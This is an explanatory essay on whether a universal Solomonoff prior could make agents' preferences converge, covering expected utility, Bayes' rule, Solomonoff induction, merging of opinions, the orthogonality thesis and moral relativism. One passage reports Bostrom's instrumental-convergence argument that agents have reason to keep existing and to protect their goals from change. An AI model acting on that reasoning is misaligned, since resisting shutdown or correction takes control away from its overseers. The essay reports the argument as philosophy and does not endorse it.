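# Could one universal prior make all agents' preferences converge? Simplicity, induction and moral relativism

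## Priors, goals and moral relativism

A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible worlds before it has any evidence about which one it is in. Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities, hold that every reasoner has to start from some prior, but they disagree about whether one prior is the right one. The best-known candidate gives simpler worlds more weight. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation among those that fit the facts equally well.

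Some writers suggest that if a single prior is correct for all reasoners, agents who reason correctly might also come to want the same things. A more cautious version is that a person who accepts Occam's razor as objectively right has lost a main reason for thinking that morality is relative. Both suggestions draw on decision theory, the theory of induction (inference from observed cases to unobserved ones) and metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true).

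### How a prior and a utility function lead to a choice

Decision theorists describe an agent by what it believes and what it prefers. They write its beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

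where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. A rational agent, on this theory, picks the act with the highest expected utility.

In the encyclopedia's example, a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

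A change in either input can reverse the decision. If the chance of rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella is worth 6 and she should leave it. If the chance of rain stays at 0.6 but the utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 8 for dry and free, and 2 for wet, leaving the umbrella is worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4. The order of the outcomes is unchanged, but getting wet is now a smaller loss relative to the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Two walkers can therefore agree on the chance of rain and on how to rank the outcomes, and still rationally do different things.

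"Utility" in this sense measures preference, not necessarily pleasure or self-interest. A person who would rather die than let her child die has a utility function that ranks her child's death below her own.

The figure of 0.6 is not itself a prior, since the walker has presumably looked at the sky. Bayes' rule connects the two. After evidence e, the probability of a possible world w is

P(w | e) = P(e | w) · P(w) / P(e)

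so each world gains or loses weight according to how strongly it led one to expect the evidence. P(w) is the prior. The rule governs how an agent revises its weights and is silent on what they should be at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrated the gap in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. An observer who began by treating every proportion of red as equally likely will put the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7. A second observer can follow Bayes' rule just as strictly and arrive at 2/7, because she began with a different belief about the barrel. Neither has miscalculated. Taken further, this gives the counter-inductive agent, whose prior makes it expect past patterns to fail.

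Standard decision theory gives no reason to favor either of the two observers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. It covers only whether an agent's attitudes are coherent. Showing that one prior is right, or that some goals are more rational than others, requires something beyond this theory.

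### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her life counts as 1 and her death as 0, these are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding penicillin, so the person wants to give it. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would want her to live just as much as before.

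In the formula, terminal goals belong to the utility function U and instrumental goals depend on the probabilities P, so a shared prior can make some preferences converge. In Yudkowsky's example of gun control, both sides want less crime, but one thinks a ban would reduce it and the other thinks a ban would increase it. If they reasoned from the same prior and had the same evidence, that disagreement would go away. He doubted that the same would happen with arguments over female circumcision, because the parties there seem to have different terminal goals.

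It is often hard to tell whether people disagree about facts or about terminal goals, because they understand the structure of their own goals poorly. Most people want to reduce crime for the sake of lives and happiness, for example, though it sounds like an end in itself. Some disputes that look like clashes of terminal goals may therefore turn out to be factual. A relativist can accept all of this, because the contested question is what happens to the disagreements that remain once the factual ones are resolved.

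### Beliefs, terminal goals and behaviour

Agents can converge in their beliefs, their terminal goals or their behaviour, and agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others.

Beliefs are the simplest case. By Bayes' rule, agents with a common prior and the same evidence must end up with the same probabilities. If their evidence differs, their beliefs may differ too, but only because of that evidence.

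Terminal goals converge when agents rank whole outcomes in the same way. Having goals of the same form is not enough. Two shipwrecked sailors may each want to survive, but they may fight over the last place in the boat.

There is a strong initial case that agents can share all their beliefs and differ in their terminal goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states the general idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final (terminal) goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version, which excluded goals too complex for an agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong pointed to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner that forms its expectations from Solomonoff's prior, a simplicity-weighted prior over computable hypotheses, and pursues whatever reward signal it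 is given. Two copies with different reward signals would therefore start from the same prior and aim at different things. AIXI cannot be built, because no computer can carry out its calculations, but it shows that agents with the same prior and different goals are a coherent possibility. It does not show that all such goals are equally reasonable, because the goal is an input that nothing in AIXI's design assesses.

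In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote of intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than skill at prediction and planning. He used the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but observed that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. So even if the orthogonality thesis is true, whether a terminal goal can be irrational remains an open question.

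Agents' behaviour can converge while their terminal goals remain different. An agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that wants only to calculate digits of pi both have a reason to stay in existence, since neither can do its work otherwise. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. He also argued that an agent has a reason to protect its present goals from change, because it is less likely to achieve a goal that it no longer has. This counts against any drift towards common goals, since the shared behaviour preserves the goals that distinguish each agent from the others. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a terminal goal so that others will deal with it.

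Similar behaviour does not imply similar beliefs either. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet will carry an umbrella, and so will someone who expects a downpour but only slightly minds getting wet.

### Relativism, realism and error theory

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of some agent or group. "Eating animals is wrong" might be true by one society's standards and false by another's, with no further fact about which society is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* divides the position into two parts. The negative part is that moral judgments lack the authority objectivists claim for them. Relativists generally support this by arguing that reason cannot resolve many fundamental moral disagreements. The positive part is that moral judgments have a more limited authority within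 a group. Relativism in this sense is a thesis about truth or justification, which goes beyond the observation, which objectivists also accept, that people hold different moral opinions.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's stance towards them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *morality is objective* uses the term in this sense. Some writers use "realism" more loosely, for the view that moral claims can be true or false at all. Many relativists would count as realists in this looser sense, so people have often argued about realism while meaning different things by it.

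Error theorists reject both realism and relativism. They agree with realists that ordinary moral claims are meant to state objective facts, but they think there are no such facts, so all claims of the form "this is wrong" are false. J. L. Mackie, who gave the position its modern form in 1977, argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in our experience, and he took this as a reason to doubt that they exist. An argument that works against relativists may not affect error theorists who rely on this reason.

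Whether moral realism is true is also a separate question from whether agents' goals converge. Moral facts could exist and leave many agents unmoved. Bostrom allowed for this when he noted that an agent could plan perfectly well while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp such facts. Even if all agents happened to want the same things, a relativist could still maintain that moral truth depends on their standards. But convergence of terminal goals would undermine the relativist's usual evidence, which is the existence of disagreements that reason cannot settle.

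### Where the question comes from

David Hume raised two problems that lie behind the debate. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he asked what justifies inferring the future from past experience. The inference assumes that the future will resemble the past, and any appeal to experience to support that assumption already relies on it. He also held that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire, and that a desire as such is not contrary to reason. Bostrom and Armstrong both compared the orthogonality thesis with this view of motivation, although Bostrom argued that his thesis could hold even if Hume's view were false.

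Hume was thus sceptical about both induction and morality. A person who regards Occam's razor as objectively correct and morality as relative keeps his scepticism about morality but drops his scepticism about induction, and it is fair to ask whether someone can so easily hold one without the other.

The question took its present form on LessWrong between 2008 and 2013. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no argument could persuade every possible mind, because minds are physical systems, and for any system that accepts an argument, one could specify another that rejects it. He concluded only that objectivity, if it exists, cannot consist in the power to persuade all minds. The following year Wei Dai, a computer scientist and regular contributor, asked in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* what the weights in a prior stand for. He could find no prior free of arbitrary information, and he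 leaned towards reading the weights as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world. In 2011 a commenter claimed that goals can be more or less rational because an objectively justifiable universal prior exists. By 2013 contributors were disputing whether the lack of universally persuasive arguments threatens morality any more than it threatens science. Most of this discussion took place in short posts and comment threads, and the arguments often need filling in before one can assess them.

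### The claims at issue

Three claims need testing.

1. One prior is objectively right, so that an agent with a different one is making a mistake and does not merely differ in taste.
2. Sharing that prior would fix agents' terminal goals, or would at least rank some terminal goals as more rational than others.
3. Anyone who is a relativist about morality must also be a relativist about induction.

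People have used an Occamian prior, one that favours simple worlds, to argue against relativism in two ways. The direct way is to argue that the prior itself bears on goals, for instance because beliefs and preferences play interchangeable roles in producing choices, or because simplicity should count in favour of a goal as it does for a hypothesis. If such an argument succeeded, it would give positive guidance about what to want. It requires an objectively right prior and a step from that prior to the utility function, and the example of AIXI makes that step look difficult.

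The other way is the parity argument, in which the prior has no bearing on goals. If someone is a moral relativist because no argument for a moral view would convince every possible mind, then she should also be a relativist about Occam's razor, since no argument for it would convince a counter-inductive agent. This does not require a unique correct prior. She only has to think ordinary inductive reasoning is objectively better than the counter-inductive kind, even if she regards several Occamian priors as equally good. The argument also supports a weaker conclusion, since it could remove one reason for relativism without showing that any particular moral claim is true. A relativist can answer it by giving up the objectivity of induction too. How hard this is to accept depends on what justification Occam's razor has beyond seeming natural to humans, and the most developed attempt to justify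 it starts from Solomonoff's prior.

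## Solomonoff's prior and the case for one right starting point

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) founded algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in data by the length of the programs that produce it. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning that would overcome the shortcomings of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's earlier theory. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) described several models of induction, including one in which the prior probability of a sequence of symbols depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. He offered few rigorous results at the time. The theorems that now support his prior came later, from him and others, such as the mathematician Leonid Levin.

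### How the prior works

The theory applies to strings of 0s and 1s. A record of observations can usually take this form, so a question about tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven becomes a question about the next digit.

A hypothesis is a program that prints such a string. One program prints 0 for ever, and another prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever. Both fit a record of ten 0s, but their eleventh digits differ. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, wrote both programs in Python, where the all-0s program takes two lines and the other takes several more.

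Solomonoff ran programs on a universal Turing machine, which is called the reference machine. It is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program. Its programs are strings of bits (binary digits), so each has a definite length, but the same computation can take a longer or shorter program on a different reference machine.

A program p of length ℓ(p) has the weight 2^−ℓ(p), which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for every bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability that the data begin with a string x is the sum of these weights over the programs whose output begins with x:

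M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum covers only minimal programs, which would no longer print x if their last bit were removed. Otherwise the same program would be counted repeatedly with useless bits added to the end. M(x) is therefore the probability that the reference machine prints x when its input is random noise. The predicted probability that the next digit after x is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea independently. A number made of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a thousand random digits have high complexity because no program for them is much shorter than one that lists them all. The shortest program for x contributes the most to the sum, and a program n bits longer contributes 2^−n times as much. In *Algorithmic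 probability*, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) cite Levin's theorem that, for finite strings, the whole sum is within a constant factor of 2^−K(x).

Hypotheses can also be probabilistic, for example that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. In that version of the theory, each hypothesis ν is a probability distribution with weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain that the two versions agree up to a constant factor, roughly because any probabilistic process is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

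### How evidence reverses the initial odds

Suppose hypothesis A is that every digit is a fair coin flip, and hypothesis B is that the digits follow a particular repeating pattern. If the shortest program for A is 10 bits long and the shortest for B is 20 bits long, their prior weights are 2^−10 and 2^−20, so A starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour.

The digits that then arrive all fit the pattern. Each had a probability of 1/2 under A and 1 under B, so by Bayes' rule each digit halves the odds of A against B.

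| Digits that fit the pattern | Odds of A to B | Probability of B, if A and B are the only candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 1 to 32 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.999 |

Ten digits cancel the ten extra bits, and ten more reverse the original odds. A single digit that broke the pattern would reduce B's probability to zero.

A program that lists the observed digits cannot gain an advantage in this way. Each digit adds about one bit to the program and so halves its prior weight, which cancels the gain from "predicting" it. B does better because its program stays the same length while its successful predictions accumulate.

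The prior matters most when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program have both printed exactly the digits observed so far, the odds still favor the shorter program by 1,024 to 1, and will until the outputs differ.

### Dominance and the error bound

Let μ be the process that actually generates the data, and suppose that it is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. It is then one of the hypotheses, with weight 2^−K(μ). The prior probability of a string is a weighted sum of the probabilities under all the hypotheses, and no term in the sum is negative. It follows that for every string x

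M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x)

where M now stands for the version with probabilistic hypotheses. This property is known as dominance. If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, the prior probability of the data can be lower than the true one by a factor of up to 2^100. That is an enormous number, but it does not grow with the data. Over a million digits it comes to one ten-thousandth of a bit per digit.

Dominance leads to a limit on prediction errors. At each step, take the difference between the probability of a 0 under M and its probability under μ, and square it. Hutter and colleagues credit Solomonoff with proving, in 1978, that for binary sequences the expected total of these squared errors is at most

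K(μ) · (ln 2)/2

even if the sequence never ends. The proof is short. By dominance, the natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) never exceeds K(μ) ln 2. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of contributions from the separate steps, and each contribution is at least twice the expected squared error at that step. So twice the total squared error is at most K(μ) ln 2.

For a process of 100 bits the limit is about 35. An error of 0.5 in a probability adds its square, 0.25, to the total, so the expected number of predictions that are wrong by 0.5 or more is at most 139. For errors of 0.1 or more, it is at most 3,466. Some errors may come late, but in the long run the predictions approach those of someone who knew μ from the start.

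Squared error may not be what an agent cares about, since some mistakes, like leaving the umbrella at home before a downpour, are worse than others. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound for any measure of loss that lies between 0 and 1. The square root of the Solomonoff predictor's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the total for a predictor that knows μ by at most √(2K(μ) ln 2), which is about 11.8 for a process of 100 bits. If the predictor that knows μ has a total expected loss of 1,000,000, the Solomonoff predictor's is at most about 1,024,000.

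This matters for the claim that one prior is right for everyone, because the same prior works for agents who care about avoiding very different mistakes. However, the bound assumes that an agent's predictions don't affect the sequence.

The true process might not be computable. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, Yudkowsky argued that the prior does not depend on assuming a computable universe. It only has to compete with computable ways of predicting the universe. Dominance holds for every computable predictor, whether or not it is the true process. A computable predictor that can be specified in 100 bits assigns no sequence more than 2^100 times the probability that M does.

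The reverse is not true of every rival. Suppose a counter-inductive agent who has seen k 1s in a row gives a probability of 1/(k + 2) to the next digit being 1. Her probability for ten 1s in a row is 1 in 39,916,800, while an ordinary agent who uses (k + 1)/(k + 2) gives them 1 in 11. Because her rule is computable, the Solomonoff predictor always gives a sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability she gives it. As a run of 1s grows, however, her probability for it shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the predictor's. This is a real asymmetry between induction and counter-induction, but she can reply that her own prior makes such runs extremely improbable, so the loss hardly counts.

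### Why this looks like a vindication of Occam's razor

Solomonoff's prior is defined to favour simple hypotheses, so the fact that it favours them cannot by itself justify Occam's razor. Its defenders instead cite the error bound and a derivation that starts from indifference.

The error bound is proportional to the complexity of the true process μ, so an agent with this prior learns simple worlds quickly and complex ones slowly. But an agent doesn't need to prefer simplicity to succeed eventually. The same proof works for any prior that gives μ a positive weight w, with a bound of ½ ln(1/w). An agent could list the computable hypotheses in an arbitrary order, give the nth a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), and still eventually learn the truth. The weights 2^−K add efficiency. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker.

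A preference for simpler programs can be derived from indifference between strings of bits. Suppose that the world runs on some program of at most 100 bits, and that all 100-bit strings are equally likely. A 10-bit program works the same way whatever bits follow it, so 2^90 of the strings amount to that program. A 20-bit program accounts for only 2^80, so the shorter program is 1,024 times as likely. Rathmanner and Hutter see this derivation as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor.

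A counting argument needs even fewer assumptions but reaches a weaker conclusion. At most a hundred programs can each have a probability of 0.01 or more, and the number is also finite for any other positive threshold. All programs beyond a certain length must therefore fall below the threshold, so any prior over infinitely many programs eventually favours shorter ones. But such a prior could still favour longer programs up to a length of a trillion bits, and the argument doesn't require each extra bit to halve the weight.

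None of this shows that the world is simple. If the true process took a billion bits to specify, the limit on total squared error would be about 350 million, which is too high to be useful within a human lifetime. Hume's problem also remains. Rathmanner and Hutter accept his charge of circularity, but they give a bound on future errors that does not assume the future will resemble the past. Its main term is the complexity of the true process given the data so far. They imagine an endless sequence of copies of one image that takes about a million bits to describe. The bound is about a million before the first copy arrives and falls to a small constant once the agent has seen it, because "repeat that image" is a short program. If the future were going to be quite unlike the past, the bound would stay high, but an agent cannot tell from the bound which situation it is in.

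The prior also has some odd consequences. After n 1s in a row, the probability that the next bit is a 0 is roughly 2^−K(n), which is higher when n is a simpler number. A non-black raven is therefore more likely after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093, because a million is the simpler number. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this on the ground that simple numbers occur more often in a structured world, and they note that both probabilities are tiny.

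### The case for objectivity

Rathmanner and Hutter describe objective priors as based on rational principles that should apply to anyone without relevant knowledge. An agent that has observed nothing has no experience to reason from, so if a prior is right for one such agent, it ought to be right for all of them.

The traditional rule for a state of ignorance is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to all possibilities when nothing favours one of them. The results depend on how one describes the possibilities, so two agents who both claim to assume nothing can make different predictions. Suppose someone will draw 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. An agent who treats every number of black draws from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely learns from experience, and after 999 black balls gives the last ball a 1,000/1,001 chance of being black.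 An agent who treats every sequence of colours as equally likely still gives it a chance of 1/2, because under that assumption earlier draws are never evidence about later ones.

Indifference has two further problems. It cannot apply to an infinite list of hypotheses, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. And if every proportion of black ravens is equally likely, a proportion of exactly 100% has probability zero, so no number of black ravens could confirm that all ravens are black. Solomonoff's prior gives that hypothesis positive weight, and Rathmanner and Hutter show that its probability approaches 1 as black ravens accumulate, if the hypothesis is true and a computable process generates the observations. They also report that the prior is approximately unaffected by redescription, because a simple change of description adds only a few bits to the length of a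 program.

Supporters of Solomonoff's prior argue that an agent in total ignorance should not rule out any computable world. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so ruling out a world risks an error that no evidence could correct, and the agent has no grounds for taking that risk. They say it should instead follow the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts. Since it cannot weight infinitely many hypotheses equally, it should favor simplicity, giving simpler ones more weight. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, credits Solomonoff with uniting Epicurus and Occam in a single theory. On their account, an agent that uses this prior will eventually succeed in every computable world. Neth, who is critical of the theory, calls the prior a "universal pattern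 detector" in this sense. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and call it "completely objective".

Hutter and colleagues offer another reason to think that the prior is more than one option among many. Three definitions of its version for finite strings agree up to a constant factor: the distribution that dominates all others in a broad class, the probability that a machine with random input prints a given string, and the quantity 2^−K(x). They say mathematicians usually take such agreement as a sign that an object is objectively important. The agreement is good evidence that Solomonoff did not invent something arbitrary, but the prior's mathematical importance does not settle whether anyone ought to believe in accordance with it.

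The argument from ignorance also relies on more than ignorance. It derives Occam's razor from indifference between programs, whereas indifference between sequences makes learning impossible. The main reason to prefer programs is that an agent who does so will learn. This seems a good reason, but it depends on first accepting success in every computable world as the standard.

By that standard, the counter-inductive agent who inverts the usual probabilities fails, since her predictions keep getting worse in a world of nothing but 1s. A milder version of her would pass if she gave every computable world some weight, even if she placed most of it on worlds where patterns soon break. She would eventually learn, though perhaps only after a very long run of mistaken predictions. So the case for objectivity is strong against agents who rule out regularities but much weaker against those who start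 by doubting them. It is also open to the objections that the prior depends on a reference machine and that no program can compute it exactly.

### Merging of opinions

Agents that start from different priors may still come to agree if they share evidence. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on this in 1962. Parmigiani (2012) summarized it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

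The condition in brackets stands for absolute continuity. A prior Q is absolutely continuous with respect to a prior P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so the agent with prior P has not ruled out anything that the agent with prior Q thinks possible. Suppose that both agents watch the same sequence and update by Bayes' rule. By the theorem, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event in the whole future shrinks to zero as they observe more, with probability 1 according to Q. If neither agent rules out anything that the other thinks possible, both can be certain in advance that they will come to agree.

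QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with simulations, illustrates this with two people who watch the same coin. The sceptic initially gives heads a chance of about 0.11 and the optimist about 0.89, but neither rules out any range of biases. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about 0.01 after 600 flips. Their largest disagreement about the entire future falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. (For a coin with one fixed bias, the convergence strictly follows from a different theorem, because each person gave any exact bias a probability of zero.)

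The condition requires more than agreement about which finite sequences are possible. Suppose one person is certain that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.5 and another is certain that it is exactly 0.6. Both think any finite run of flips could happen, but they are certain of different long-run frequencies. No finite amount of evidence changes either view, so their opinions never merge.

Neth applies the theorem to Solomonoff's prior. Two versions of the prior with different reference machines dominate each other up to a constant factor, so anything with positive probability under one has positive probability under the other, and their predictions merge. Defenders of the prior take this to mean that the arbitrariness left by the choice of machine is temporary.

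The theorem gives only limited support to the idea that one prior is right. If evidence eventually overrides the differences between many priors, agents can agree without any of them having started from the correct one. Two agents' beliefs could also merge perfectly and still be wrong if both agents excluded the real process at the start.

Merging applies only to beliefs. If the sceptic has bet on tails and the optimist on heads, they may come to agree almost exactly about the next flip but will still hope for different results.

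## Whether the right prior would also make some goals more rational

In the 2011 exchange on LessWrong, one commenter argued that goals can be more or less rational because one can transform priors and utility functions into each other, and because there is an objectively justifiable universal prior. He did not think that disputes about the choice of reference machine affected this.

Other participants asked what transformation he had in mind. One pointed out that a prior and a utility function both assign a number to each possible world, but that this alone does not make them interchangeable. The reply was that an agent's choices depend only on the product of the two. If the prior gives a world half as much weight and the utility function doubles everything at stake in it, the agent will make the same choices.

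### The product of prior and utility

In the thread, this point was traced to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose textbook *Probability Theory* has a chapter on decisions. The chapter opens with a robot that tests items from a batch and has to accept the batch, reject it or test again. The robot can use probability theory to work out how likely the batch is to be bad. The theory doesn't determine how high that probability should be before the robot changes its decision, because that also depends on the costs of wrong decisions and of further tests.

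Suppose that accepting a bad batch costs nine times as much as rejecting a good one, and no further tests are available. The robot should then reject any batch with more than a 10% chance of being bad. Someone who saw only which batches it rejected could not tell whether its designers had assigned a high cost to accepting bad batches or a high prior probability to batches being bad.

The same thing can happen with two people. Suppose two farmers must choose a crop before they know whether the summer will be wet or dry. The first thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely, and she values a full harvest at 2 in a wet summer and 8 in a dry one, when food is scarce. The second gives a wet summer a probability of 0.8, and he values a full harvest at 1.25 in a wet summer and 20 in a dry one.

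| | Wet summer: probability × stake | Dry summer: probability × stake |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Second farmer | 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| First farmer with the second farmer's prior | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |

One crop gives a full harvest in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, so both farmers give it an expected utility of 1. A second crop does the reverse and is worth 4 to both. A third, hardier crop gives 60% of a harvest in either summer, which makes it worth 3. Both farmers plant the second crop, and they would also agree about any other crop.

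The two farmers also choose alike after getting new evidence. Suppose both hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet summer as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, the first farmer's probability of a wet summer rises to 2/3 and the second's to 8/9. For both, the dry-summer crop now has exactly twice the expected utility of the wet-summer crop, so both choose it.

If someone convinces the first farmer that the second farmer's prior is the right one, she may change her mind about the weather but keep her stakes of 2 and 8. Both products are then 1.6, so the two specialised crops are worth the same to her, and she switches to the hardy crop, which is worth 1.92. Or she may go on choosing as she always has. An onlooker who insists on the new prior then has to redescribe her stakes as 1.25 and 20, even though nothing about her has changed.

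One can trade a prior against a utility function only within limits. If an agent gives a world no weight, no stake in that world, however large, will affect her choices. The trade also requires a harvest to be worth different amounts in different summers. If a prize were worth the same in either summer, the first farmer would not mind which she bet on, while the second would bet on a wet one. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice assumes that the value of a prize does not vary in this way, so it can derive a single set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. Without that assumption, her preferences do not reveal a single set. In the rival theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, too, one set of preferences is generally compatible with more than one set of probabilities.

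### From irrational beliefs to irrational goals

Beyond the arithmetic, the commenter argued that nobody observes an agent's prior or utility function separately, and that the distinction between them may not match any real division within the agent. He also asked whether decisions might be more fundamental than beliefs and preferences, though he was not certain.

With that addition, his claim becomes a serious argument. Suppose that the counter-inductive agent has an objectively mistaken prior. If that prior is computable, we can describe a second agent who makes all the same choices but has Solomonoff's prior. She expects patterns to continue, but cares enormously about what happens in the worlds where they break. This is always possible because Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every world that a computable prior does. If there is nothing more to beliefs and goals than the choices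 they produce, these are two descriptions of the same agent. She is irrational under the first description, so she must also be irrational under the second. Since her prior is correct under the second, her goals must be at fault.

The argument treats her prior in two incompatible ways. If her choices are the only facts, nobody has a mistaken prior, since one can always describe an agent's choices using the right prior and suitable stakes. The first step, that she is irrational because of her prior, then fails. If there is also a fact about what she expects, she may be surprised each time the sun rises, and would say so if asked. The second agent isn't surprised, so the two agents differ, and a fault in the first one's expectations gives no reason to find fault with the second one's goals.

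People are more like the agents for whom there is a further fact about what they expect. They report their expectations, are surprised when events contradict them, and can often explain whether they carried an umbrella because they expected rain or merely because they hate getting wet. This evidence is imperfect, but it is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

A defender could judge whole patterns of choice as rational or irrational, instead of judging beliefs and goals separately. The pattern that farmers 1 and 4 share would then be either rational or not. This avoids the inconsistency, but it leaves the defender with no standard for deciding which patterns are rational. The limits on error and loss that support Solomonoff's prior apply equally to a farmer who wants a large harvest and to one who wants to ruin his neighbour, so they cannot favour one pattern over the other.

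### Two equations and three unknowns

Another participant in the thread put the objection in terms of simultaneous equations. The three unknowns are an agent's prior, its goals and its actions. One equation sets the prior equal to the universal prior, and the other gives the actions as a function of the prior and the goals. Two equations in three unknowns do not generally have a unique solution, so one has to know the actions to work out the goals, or the goals to work out the actions.

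He compared this to arranging pebbles in a rectangle. If someone discovers that the ideal width is 13, 130 pebbles should go in a rectangle 10 long, and 260 in one 20 long. The discovery gives the right relation between the length and the number of pebbles, but not what either should be. In the same way, an objectively right prior would give the right relation between an agent's goals and its actions.

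For a fixed prior, two utility functions U and V give the same preferences among all gambles over whole outcomes if and only if

V = aU + b

where a is a positive number and b is any number. These only change the unit and the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the walker with the umbrella doubles her utilities of 5, 10 and 0 and adds 3 to each, she gets 13, 23 and 3 and will make the same choices as before, whatever the chance of rain. No such conversion leads from 5, 10 and 0 to 4, 8 and 2, which is why switching to those utilities could reverse her decision.

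If two agents' utility functions differ in more than their unit and zero point, the agents will therefore make different choices in some situation, even if they share a prior. Sharing a prior would make it easier to infer other people's goals from their behaviour, because we would already know their prior, but the goals could still be anything.

A third equation requires a theory of which goals are rational. Some philosophers think being rational involves responding correctly to reasons as well as having coherent attitudes. According to *Which Reasons?* (2021), this idea was often taken for granted in the late twentieth century, then lost support under criticism, and has since been revived. On this view, a woman who devotes herself to counting the blades of grass in her garden, and carefully tracks her progress, may be perfectly coherent but still irrational, because she has no good reason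 to count them.

The article favours a version in which an agent's reasons depend on her evidence. A prior would matter here because it helps determine what the evidence supports. It could settle, for example, whether the person whose sister has pneumonia has reason to give her penicillin. But he has that reason only because his sister's survival is worth something, which probabilities can't establish. A philosopher who believes in such reasons can call some terminal goals irrational, but her claim would rest on a theory of reasons and wouldn't require a universal prior.

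### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The underdetermination argument is a mathematical counterpart to Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. In the *Treatise*, he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In decision theory, someone with that preference has an unusual utility function, which can be combined with any prior.

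Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, whereas the underdetermination argument is about what a prior implies. The argument supports the thesis most directly for ideal agents. AIXI, the ideal reasoner that Armstrong used as an example, originally pursued a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards with a general utility function over AIXI's history of actions and observations. The agent keeps the universal mixture of environments whichever of these functions it has.

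Real agents' goals might still converge. When Armstrong posted his version of the thesis on LessWrong, a commenter suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain level of intelligence. If that ability reliably led agents to one particular goal, all sufficiently intelligent agents would share that goal. Armstrong replied that he had only meant to show that such convergence was very unlikely, and asked why the suggestion should sound any more plausible than the same claim about mathematical ability.

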